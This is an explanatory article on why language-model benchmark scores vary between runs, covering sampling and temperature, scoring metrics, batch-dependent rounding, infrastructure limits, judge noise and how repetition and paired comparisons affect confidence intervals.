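# Run-to-run variance in language-model benchmark scores, and what majority voting and tree search do to it

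## What is a benchmark score, and what does it mean for it to vary between runs?

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a way to check the answers, such as an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for code. The score is the percentage of questions that a model gets right. Most models use random sampling to write their answers, so a second complete pass through the same questions usually gives a somewhat different score. Each pass is called a run, and the variation in scores between them is called run-to-run variance, or run noise.

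Two common techniques, majority voting and tree search, can affect run-to-run variance. In majority voting, the model answers each question several times and the system returns the most common answer. In tree search, the system builds a solution step by step, trying several continuations and dropping the weak ones. Developers use both mostly to raise the score. Whether they also make it vary less between runs depends on how chance enters the score.

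### From question to score

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) scores models on newly released mathematics competitions as follows. The prompt instructs the model to put its final answer in a box, a formatting command that software can find. A program extracts the answer, converts it to a symbolic expression and checks whether it equals the correct answer, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. A second language model makes the same comparison, and a person reviews any disagreement. Each response scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The model answers each question four times, and its benchmark score is the average over all the responses.

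Only the boxed answer counts in these competitions, so a sound argument with an error in the last line earns 0 and a lucky guess earns 1.

Code benchmarks grade answers with tests instead of an answer key. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

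### Sampled decoding and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampled decoding draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

The temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1 these stay the same. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token is drawn more often. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, which are closer together. Temperature zero refers to the limit, greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

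A single token rarely matters, but solutions are long. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which describes a model for mathematics and code, allows up to 32,768 tokens per response at temperature 0.6. An unusual token sampled early can change the rest of the solution. Often the final answer is still the same, but if it changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the score changes too.

Greedy decoding, which sets the temperature to zero, can reduce variation between runs. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) takes one solution per question at temperature zero and 1,024 at every other setting up to 1.2, which is sensible if repeated runs at zero give identical solutions. In practice, small numerical differences between computations can make those solutions differ. Several current models have to be measured with sampling because temperature zero is unavailable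 or unwise. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning.

### Four ways of scoring eight answers

When a model answers the same question several times, its answers can be combined into a score in more than one way. For example, the correct answer might be 72, and eight sampled solutions might end in 72, 72, 72, 68, 68, 70, 80 and 144.

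- **pass@1** is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. It is a property of the model and nobody observes it directly.
- **avg@8** is the share of the eight answers that are right, here 3/8 or 37.5%. It estimates pass@1.
- **maj@8** asks whether the most common answer is right. Here 72 has three votes and 68 has two, so the question counts as solved, 100%. The winner needs the most votes and not more than half of them.
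- **pass@8** asks whether at least one of the eight is right. It also gives 100%.

For a whole benchmark, each figure is the average over the questions. *Residual Advantage* (2026), for instance, uses sets of 30 competition problems and takes eight answers to each, for 240 answers per set. Its avg@8 is the number of correct answers divided by 240, and its pass@8 is the number of problems with at least one correct answer divided by 30.

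If one of the three correct solutions comes out as 68 instead, avg@8 drops from 37.5% to 25%. The majority vote goes to 68, so maj@8 falls from 100% to 0%, while pass@8 does not change. Because one changed answer affects the three scores differently, a statement about "the variance of the score" means little unless it specifies which score.

The figures also describe different systems. Pass@1 describes a system that samples one answer per question, and maj@8 describes one that takes a majority vote over eight samples per question. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k corresponds to a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of k samples. The choice of metric can change how models rank. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), on one question-answering benchmark, a model trained under a teacher's guidance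 scored slightly below the base model it was trained from on avg@1024 but above it on pass@1024.

There is a small trap in computing pass@k for a k below the number of samples. If the true chance p of a right answer were known, the formula would be $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that not all k attempts fail. It is tempting to put the observed 3/8 in place of p, which for k = 2 gives 61%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Their own estimator counts the pairs that one can actually pick from the eight answers: 28 in all, of which 10 contain no correct answer, so pass@2 comes to 18/28, or 64%. For n samples with c correct ones the general form is

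$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. For one model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one than a hundred similar attempts.

### The variance of a single run

To quantify the fluctuation, we can give each question i its own probability $p_i$ that a sampled answer is right. These probabilities can vary widely within one benchmark. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems for which their 12-billion-parameter model had probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) model repeated runs the same way in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where each question has its own biased coin that is tossed once per run.

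Let $X_i$ be 1 if the answer to question i is right in a given run and 0 if it is wrong. Its average is $p_i$. Because $X_i$ is only ever 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is $p_i - p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i)$. The score S is the sum of the $X_i$ divided by N. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N squared, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i).$$

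Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives this result by assuming that chance acts separately on each question. This assumption holds for the random draws of decoding but not for the random seed of a training run, because a different seed produces a different model and shifts many answers together. Zhou and colleagues add that caching or gradual changes on a provider's servers would also break the assumption.

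The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Multiplying it by 100 converts it to percentage points, the same unit as the score. On a benchmark of reasonable size, about two thirds of runs score within one standard deviation of the long-run average, and about 95% score within two.

If a benchmark has 50 questions and $p_i = 0.6$ for each, every question contributes 0.24 to a sum of 12, and the variance of the score is 12/2,500, or 0.0048. The standard deviation is therefore 6.9 percentage points. Most runs will score between 53% and 67%, and about one in twenty will score below 46% or above 74%, even though the model hasn't changed.

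Real benchmarks are seldom so uniform. Here is a second set of 50, with easy, hard and undecided questions:

| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Contribution of each question | Contribution of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.0900 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 2.50 |
| All 50 | 0.52 on average | | 5.25 |

The variance is 5.25/2,500 = 0.0021, and the standard deviation is 4.6 points. An analyst who knew only the average of 52% would probably use the plain binomial formula, $\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48/50}$, and get 7.1 points. That formula treats every question as having the same 52% chance of a correct answer. But the model nearly always gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so those questions add little variance. The ten questions at even odds are a fifth of the benchmark but contribute almost half of the variance. Each contributes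 more than five times as much as an easy question.

### How real benchmarks compare

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The binomial interval pooled over all the runs was about twice as wide as it should be for this fixed set of problems. Five matching results do not prove that a model will always pass or always fail a problem, since a model with a 0.9 chance of passing will pass five times in a row 59% of the time. The runs also used a low temperature, 0.3, but *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found something similar at 1.0. Five versions of a system built on Qwen3-8B answered each of 1,001 law questions ten times, and only 11.6% of the question-version pairs had both right and wrong answers.

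On small mathematics competitions, the spread between runs does not always match the binomial formula. The AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems a year. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists a small DeepSeek model at 28.7% on the 2024 problems with a spread of 4.8 points, where the formula predicts 8.3. For another model, Open-RS2, the spread is 7.7 points, close to the predicted 8.5. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the DeepSeek model's spread is only 0.3 points.

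The number of questions also limits how much a score can vary between runs. Each $p_i(1-p_i)$ is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of a single run on N questions cannot exceed 50 points divided by the square root of N. That is 9.1 points for 30 questions, 5 for 100 and 2.2 for 500. *Jais 3* (2026), on a family of Arabic-centric models, reports three runs per benchmark and finds that almost 90% of results vary by less than 1 point. The largest standard deviation is 4.2 points, on a benchmark of 100 questions. This is close to the 5-point maximum, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

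The variance of avg@k, the score averaged over k independent answers to each question, is the single-run variance divided by k, so the standard deviation is divided by the square root of k. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points on AIME 2024 for 16, 32 and 64 answers per question. These figures imply that a single run of that model has a standard deviation of roughly 6 or 7 points.

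### Two questions about one number

The binomial figure of 7.1 points in the example overstates how much the score varies when the same 50 questions are rerun. It is correct when each run uses 50 new questions of the same mix and asks each once, because the score then varies with the choice of questions (question noise) as well as with the randomness in the model's answers. We can therefore ask both whether a score would repeat if the model answered the same questions again and whether it measures the model's ability well.

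Wang argues that the first is enough only if these particular questions are all that matters, as in a driving test with a published list of questions or an attempt to solve specific open problems. Most people who read a benchmark score care about the ability it is meant to measure.

A score can be the same on every run and still be a poor measure of the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. At temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly varies by question and is spread evenly between one third and one, so pass@1 is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, which is correct on the three quarters of questions where that chance was above one half. The score is now 75% on every run, which is 8 points too high as a measure of the model at the temperature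 people use. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get a steadier score.

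## Why does the same model score differently each time?

The formula for the variance of a single run uses each question's chance of a right answer but doesn't explain why the outcome varies. Token sampling is the obvious cause, but scores also vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers, test machines run short of memory or time, and the programs that read and grade answers can give different results.

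### One token can change a whole solution

Once two runs differ in a single token, the model computes different probabilities for the tokens that follow, and the two texts tend to diverge.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how early runs diverge in coding agents. An agent combines a language model with a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands and edit files over many steps. In each attempt, the agent tries to fix one of the 500 software issues in the SWE-Bench-Verified benchmark, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The researchers tested three models with two scaffolds at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. With DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model trained for coding, half of all pairs of runs at temperature 1.0 had diverged by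 the fifth token.

Many of these splits lead to the same result by a different route, but others change the result. On one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues in an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times, so five attempts would include both successes and failures on 37.4% of the issues. The share is 27.1% for Devstral-2, a stronger model with 123 billion parameters.

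The benchmark score varied far less than this, because a run that fails some issues another run solved usually also solves some that the other failed. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations, and the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

Gains and losses cancel even more fully on larger benchmarks. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) ran each model ten times on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with thousands of multiple-choice questions. At temperature 1.0, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only half of the questions, but its accuracy still had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points.

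On small mathematics benchmarks, chance gains and losses on individual questions have less room to cancel out. One question is worth 3.3 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 2.5 points on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another American competition. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 different random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random draws). The paper's text gives the standard deviation between seeds as 5 to 15 points. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions can be at most 9.1 points, so the upper figure cannot be right for AIME. In the paper's table of results over ten seeds, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9.

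Even a 5-point difference between runs is enough to make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Open-RS, a family of models made by further training a small DeepSeek model, was reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Over ten seeds, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, averaged 37.0% and kept a clear lead on most of the other benchmarks.

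For *Jais 3*, the developers kept the prompts, settings and judge models the same and changed only the seed, so their three runs per benchmark come close to isolating token sampling. The small sets moved most:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation, average over the models | Most that independent answers allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR-Ar (long documents) | 100 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
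| IFEval-Ar (following instructions) | 404 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| ArabicMMLU | 14,455 | 0.2 or less | 0.4 |

The number of questions in each benchmark explains most of the pattern. AA-LCR-Ar's run-to-run variation is also closer to its maximum than that of the other small benchmarks, which suggests that it has more questions the model is about equally likely to answer correctly or incorrectly. Each question requires the model to combine information from about 100,000 tokens of documents.

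### Rounding that depends on other people's requests

Bjarnason and colleagues ran half of their combinations at temperature zero, which involves no random draws, and the scores varied as much as they did at the models' usual temperatures. DeepSWE-preview, for instance, scored from 18.2% to 21.4% on one scaffold. The standard deviation was not smaller at temperature zero in any of the six comparisons. It was larger in four, although ten runs are too few to show that the increase is real.

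Setting the temperature to zero delayed the point at which runs diverged. The typical pair of DeepSWE-preview runs diverged at token 56 instead of token 5. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs, on an issue in the web framework Django, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

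Scores differ because computers store each number with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute the probability of each token, and adding them in a different order gives very slightly different probabilities.

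When a model produces a token, the order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers normally doesn't depend on which of its many cores finishes first, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. The paper therefore rejects an explanation engineers often give, that the order varies because the cores work in parallel and whichever finishes first adds its part first.

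A server processes requests from many users together, as a batch, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on the batch size. When the batch is small, the software splits long sums into more pieces to keep all the cores busy. The rounding for the same prompt can therefore vary with how many other requests arrive at the same time. The server would return the same output if the whole set of requests were the same, but no single user controls that set.

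Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.8% and "have" 43.9% on one hardware set-up, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. Greedy decoding picks the more probable token, so the two outputs differ from that word on. Yuan and colleagues attribute these differences to the scheduling of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines disputes. Their measurements hold under either explanation because they varied the batch size and hardware directly.

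Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 responses to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 responses came out identical. The new versions are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies the same cause in SGLang, a widely used program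 for running language models, and adopts the same kind of fix.

Different texts need not mean different scores, so Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated everything in three number formats. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer digits. FP32 uses 32 bits and rounds much more finely. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points, for two of the models:

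| Model | Benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model reasons at length before it answers, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, while the Qwen model had a limit of 2,048. A longer response contains more points where the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, and runs can diverge at each one. The DeepSeek model's top two tokens are also often close in probability.

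The 9.15-point spread under greedy decoding is no smaller than the spread from sampling. *A Sober Look* reports a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the same DeepSeek model over ten sampled runs on AIME 2024. The two studies used different settings, and estimates from ten or twelve runs are rough, but greedy decoding clearly did not make this model's scores more stable. The 9.15-point spread came from changing equipment, so someone who reruns the benchmark on the same machine with the same batches should see much less variation.

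Running the model in 32-bit precision (FP32) removes nearly all of the variation but needs more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and computing in 32 as a compromise. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a lower-overhead remedy for output differences between number formats. It reduces those differences but doesn't guarantee identical outputs, and it adds less than 4% to the response time for small batches on one type of GPU.

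Hardware also matters when the model samples. *A Sober Look* tested the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over several seeds. Chance could account for much of this. If single runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 2. The highest and lowest of five such averages will typically differ by 4 or 5 points, even if all the clusters are equally good. Changing the cluster is probably much like changing the seed, in that the model writes different solutions that are not clearly better or worse.

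### Memory, time limits and server load

An agent uses memory and time on a test machine as it installs software, runs programs and waits for results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that this affected a Claude model's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test environment, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

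The difference came from how each system enforced the limits. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system treated this amount as both a guaranteed minimum and an absolute maximum, so it shut down any task that exceeded the memory limit even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same model, scaffold and tasks. Across that range, errors in the test environment fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points. The gain did not come mainly from avoiding crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1%, but the score stayed within noise because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points,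 while the score rose by almost 4.

With more memory, the agent could use heavier methods. One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some language models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects which approach succeeds, so two laboratories with different limits are giving different tests.

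The effect is smaller where tasks need fewer resources. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems, each attempted ten times. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

A fixed limit shifts every run's score in the same direction, so rerunning the benchmark will not reveal its effect. But the same limit makes scores vary when conditions change between runs. For example, if a shared server is slow at a busy hour, an agent may run out of time on a task it would otherwise have finished. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day and suspects this cause, but did not measure the effect.

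A slow hour or a crash can also affect many questions at once. The answers are then no longer independent, and the standard deviation of the score can exceed the maximum for independent answers. This seems to have happened in one of Pinhanez and colleagues' results. Mixtral 8x7B gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 98% or 99% of the MMLU-Redux questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 to 11 points. The maximum for independent answers to thousands of questions is below 1 point. A single faulty run among the ten would explain both figures, since a question counted as consistent if nine answers matched.

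### Reading and grading the answer

Scoring software has to extract the final answer from each response. Models do not always follow formatting instructions, and *Jais 3* warns that rigid extraction can then mark correct responses as wrong. An extraction rule treats the same text the same way each time, but if a model puts its answer in the expected place in only some runs, its score can vary even when the answer is always correct.

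Evaluation programs also differ in their prompts and their rules for extracting answers. *A Sober Look* compared two of them, lighteval and evalchemy, on AIME 2024 with three seeds each. The small DeepSeek model scored 26.6% with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. That 4.5-point gap may come from the difference between the programs, but sampling alone can produce a gap that large between averages of three runs on 30 questions.

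When answers are too open-ended to grade by a rule, evaluators often use another language model as a judge, which may grade the same answer differently each time. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) measured how much this adds to the variation in scores. The relevant part of the benchmark has 120 questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts split the reference answers into 5,414 claims, and three judge models vote on whether a response contains each one. The score is the share of claims the response contains.

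Shaik and colleagues collected three sets of responses from each of three chat systems and graded each set three times. When the same responses get different grades, the difference comes from the judges, while differences between the average scores of a system's three sets come mostly from the system.

| System | Average score | Standard deviation between sets of responses | Standard deviation between gradings |
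|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The judges contribute about 10% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a single graded run for GPT-5.5 Thinking and almost 30% for Claude Opus 4.7. Three sets of responses give only a rough estimate, but the system's own variation was larger than the judges' in all three cases. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore gains more from collecting new responses than from grading the old ones again.

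A judge can be consistent and still disagree with other judges. Any two of the three models reach the same verdict as the full panel on only 78% to 89% of the claims, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is stricter than the other two. Replacing one judge could therefore shift all the scores, and regrading with the original panel would not reveal this.

*Jais 3* decodes its judge models greedily and concludes that they add no sampling variation. Greedy decoding does remove the random draws, but rounding can still change a judge's verdict when it is close, just as it changes other greedy outputs.

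### What a fixed seed or temperature zero removes

With a fixed seed, the software produces the same series of random numbers in every run and uses each number to pick a token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, a number below 0.6 gives "yes" and a higher one gives "no". The number 0.60003 gives "no", but if rounding raises the probability of "yes" to 0.6001 in another run, the same number gives "yes". A fixed seed therefore makes sampled text repeatable only when the arithmetic also gives the same results in every run.

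In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) tested temperature and seed settings on six models that are now old. They used two sets of questions about compass directions, one of 100 and one of 5,760, and repeated most tests 30 times. Temperature zero with a fixed seed reduced the variation for most models, but no combination of settings made every model repeat its answers.

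The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which always gave the same results with a fixed seed. It ran locally on a Mac, while all the others ran in the cloud. Blackwell and colleagues suggest that a single machine can apply the seed consistently but a distributed system cannot. Another explanation, based on Thinking Machines' findings, is that a computer that handles one request at a time always has the same batch size.

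Scores can also differ for reasons other than the seed and temperature. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's, with the same seed and temperature zero. The average scores on the small set were 83.3% and 84.0%, a gap that chance would rarely produce over so many runs.

| Cause | Does a fixed seed remove it? | Does temperature zero remove it? | What else helps |
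|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Yes, if the arithmetic repeats | Yes | Averaging over runs |
| Rounding that depends on the batch | No | No | Software with a fixed order of addition; 32-bit arithmetic |
| Change of hardware or provider | No | No | The same equipment and software; 32-bit arithmetic for hardware |
| Memory, time limits and server load | No | No | Enough headroom; dedicated machines |
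| Judge model | Only its own sampling, if the judge has a fixed seed | Only its own sampling, if the judge runs at zero | Several gradings or judges |

Adding numbers in a fixed order makes results independent of the batch, but they may still change with a new GPU or software version. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the system being tested. DeepSWE-preview's average score on one scaffold fell from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% at zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the large set of compass questions rose from 55% to 59% with temperature zero and a fixed seed.

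Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't change the model's probabilities or bring the score closer to the model's average. For example, the small DeepSeek model that averages 28.7% on AIME 2024 might score 33% every time with one seed and 23% every time with another.

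## How much of the uncertainty comes from the run, and how much from the questions?

Averaging over many runs removes run-to-run noise, but the result still depends on which questions the benchmark contains. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and both give the same answers on every run, so there is no run-to-run noise. But if each model can answer about half of all questions of this kind, its score would vary across different sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 5 points. A 2-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better.

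### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose the N questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, and the model answers each one R times. By the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, the variance of the average score S is the sum of question noise and run noise:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}{R}\right)$$

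The first term is question noise, the spread of the chances $p_i$ between questions, and the second is run noise. Asking the same questions again shrinks only the second term, because it gives no information about questions outside the benchmark. Adding questions shrinks both terms.

With a single run, the two terms add up to the binomial variance. If $m$ is the average of the $p_i$, the first term is the mean of $p_i^2$ minus $m^2$, and the second is $m$ minus the mean of $p_i^2$, so they sum to $m(1-m)$. This is why the binomial formula was right for new questions in the earlier example of 50 easy, hard and undecided questions. In that example, the question variance is 0.145 and the run variance is 0.105. When the score is used to estimate performance on questions of this kind, its standard deviation is 7.1 points with one run, 5.8 with five runs, and 5.4 even with unlimited runs.

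Miller brought this analysis to language-model evaluation in 2024. In Miller's example, the $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a question variance of 1/12 and a run variance of 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are used. If the model answers in a single token, an evaluator can reach that limit without repeated sampling by using the probability of the correct token as the score.

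Lowering the temperature doesn't have the same effect. If the questions in this example are true-or-false, temperature zero turns each $p_i$ into 0 or 1. This removes the run noise but raises the question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, the previous total of the two. The score is therefore as uncertain a measure of ability as the score from one sampled run.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often have several questions about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. For one such test, DROP, Miller calculated a standard error (the estimated standard deviation of a score) of 1.34 points with an allowance for these groups and 0.44 without it. Several runs of one question also form a group, so treating them as separate questions makes the standard error too small in the same way.

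### What repetition bought on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured both kinds of noise for their 16 models. In March 2026, they took the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, and later dropped one because some responses were missing. Each model wrote five programs per problem with a detailed prompt and five with a minimal one, and LeetCode's judge graded all 15,840 programs. They set the temperature to 0.3 for the models that accept the setting.

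They then calculated a ceiling for each model, equal to 1 plus the run variance divided by the question variance. This is the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of the score. The width of a confidence interval shrinks by the square root of that factor. With the detailed prompt, three of the models came out as follows:

| Model | Average score | Question variance | Run variance | Ceiling | Most that repetition can narrow an interval |
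|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.218 | 0.011 | 1.05 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.188 | 0.055 | 1.29 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.090 | 0.064 | 1.71 | 23% |

Qwen-Turbo and Gemini 3 Flash are the extremes among the 14 models with consistent settings. The median ceiling is 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for a typical model. The gain is limited because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, and repetition can only average out luck on the rest. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's ceiling by just 0.05.

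The same figures give the intraclass correlation, $\rho$, which is the question variance as a share of the single-run total. It measures how strongly two runs agree because they share a question. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The variance of a score over R runs is $1+(R-1)\rho$ times what it would be if every answer came from a new question. For five runs at the median, this factor is about 4, so the 495 results for each model and prompt give only as much information about new problems as 125 independent results would.

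A high intraclass correlation can come entirely from differences in difficulty between questions, even if a model's answers to any one question are independent of each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) separates the correlation due to difficulty from any dependence between answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues' model assumes there is no such dependence.

For GPT-4.1, the correct 95% confidence interval is 18.2 points wide if the aim is to predict performance on new problems, and 4.1 points wide if only these 99 problems matter. Pooling all 495 results into one binomial calculation ignores the correlation and gives an interval 8.6 points wide, about half the correct width for the first purpose and twice the correct width for the second. The other models show much the same pattern. In simulations where Zhou and colleagues knew the true average over all problems, the pooled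 95% intervals contained it only 60% to 72% of the time.

Error bars can also be too narrow because they leave out question noise. Wang finds this mistake in the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, which include only run noise.

When the intervals are the right width, much of a leaderboard's order is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models and used a bootstrap to compare each with the next one down. They repeatedly drew 99 problems at random from the original 99, allowing repeats, and rescored all the models on each draw to see how often the order changed. At the 95% level, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were unresolved, including every pair among the top three. GPT-4.1 was ahead of GPT-4.1-mini in only 57% of the draws. Claude Haiku 4.5, in 14th place, was the only model whose rank was clear at that level.

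Even this count is lenient, because Zhou and colleagues did not correct for the chance that some of the 15 comparisons passed the 95% test by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's two-model analysis to any number of models. After comparing six models on 1,497 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, Mandujano Reyes concludes that ranking claims need both a question-by-question comparison and a correction for the number of comparisons.

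The ceilings apply to one benchmark at one temperature. Zhou and colleagues point out that this temperature, 0.3, is below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies that sample many answers, and that a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling. Their estimates of run noise also include some variation from the judge, because a program that runs close to the time limit may pass on one submission and fail on the next.

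### Comparing two models on the same questions

People often use a benchmark to find out which of two models is better, and for that they need the difference between two scores. If both models answer the same questions, an analyst can subtract their results question by question. This is called a paired comparison. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

$$\operatorname{Var}(S_A-S_B)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i^A-p_i^B)+\frac{\text{mean of }p_i^A(1-p_i^A)+\text{mean of }p_i^B(1-p_i^B)}{R}\right).$$

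Only questions that suit one model more than the other still add to the first term. The second term contains the run noise of both models, which does not cancel because their random draws are independent.

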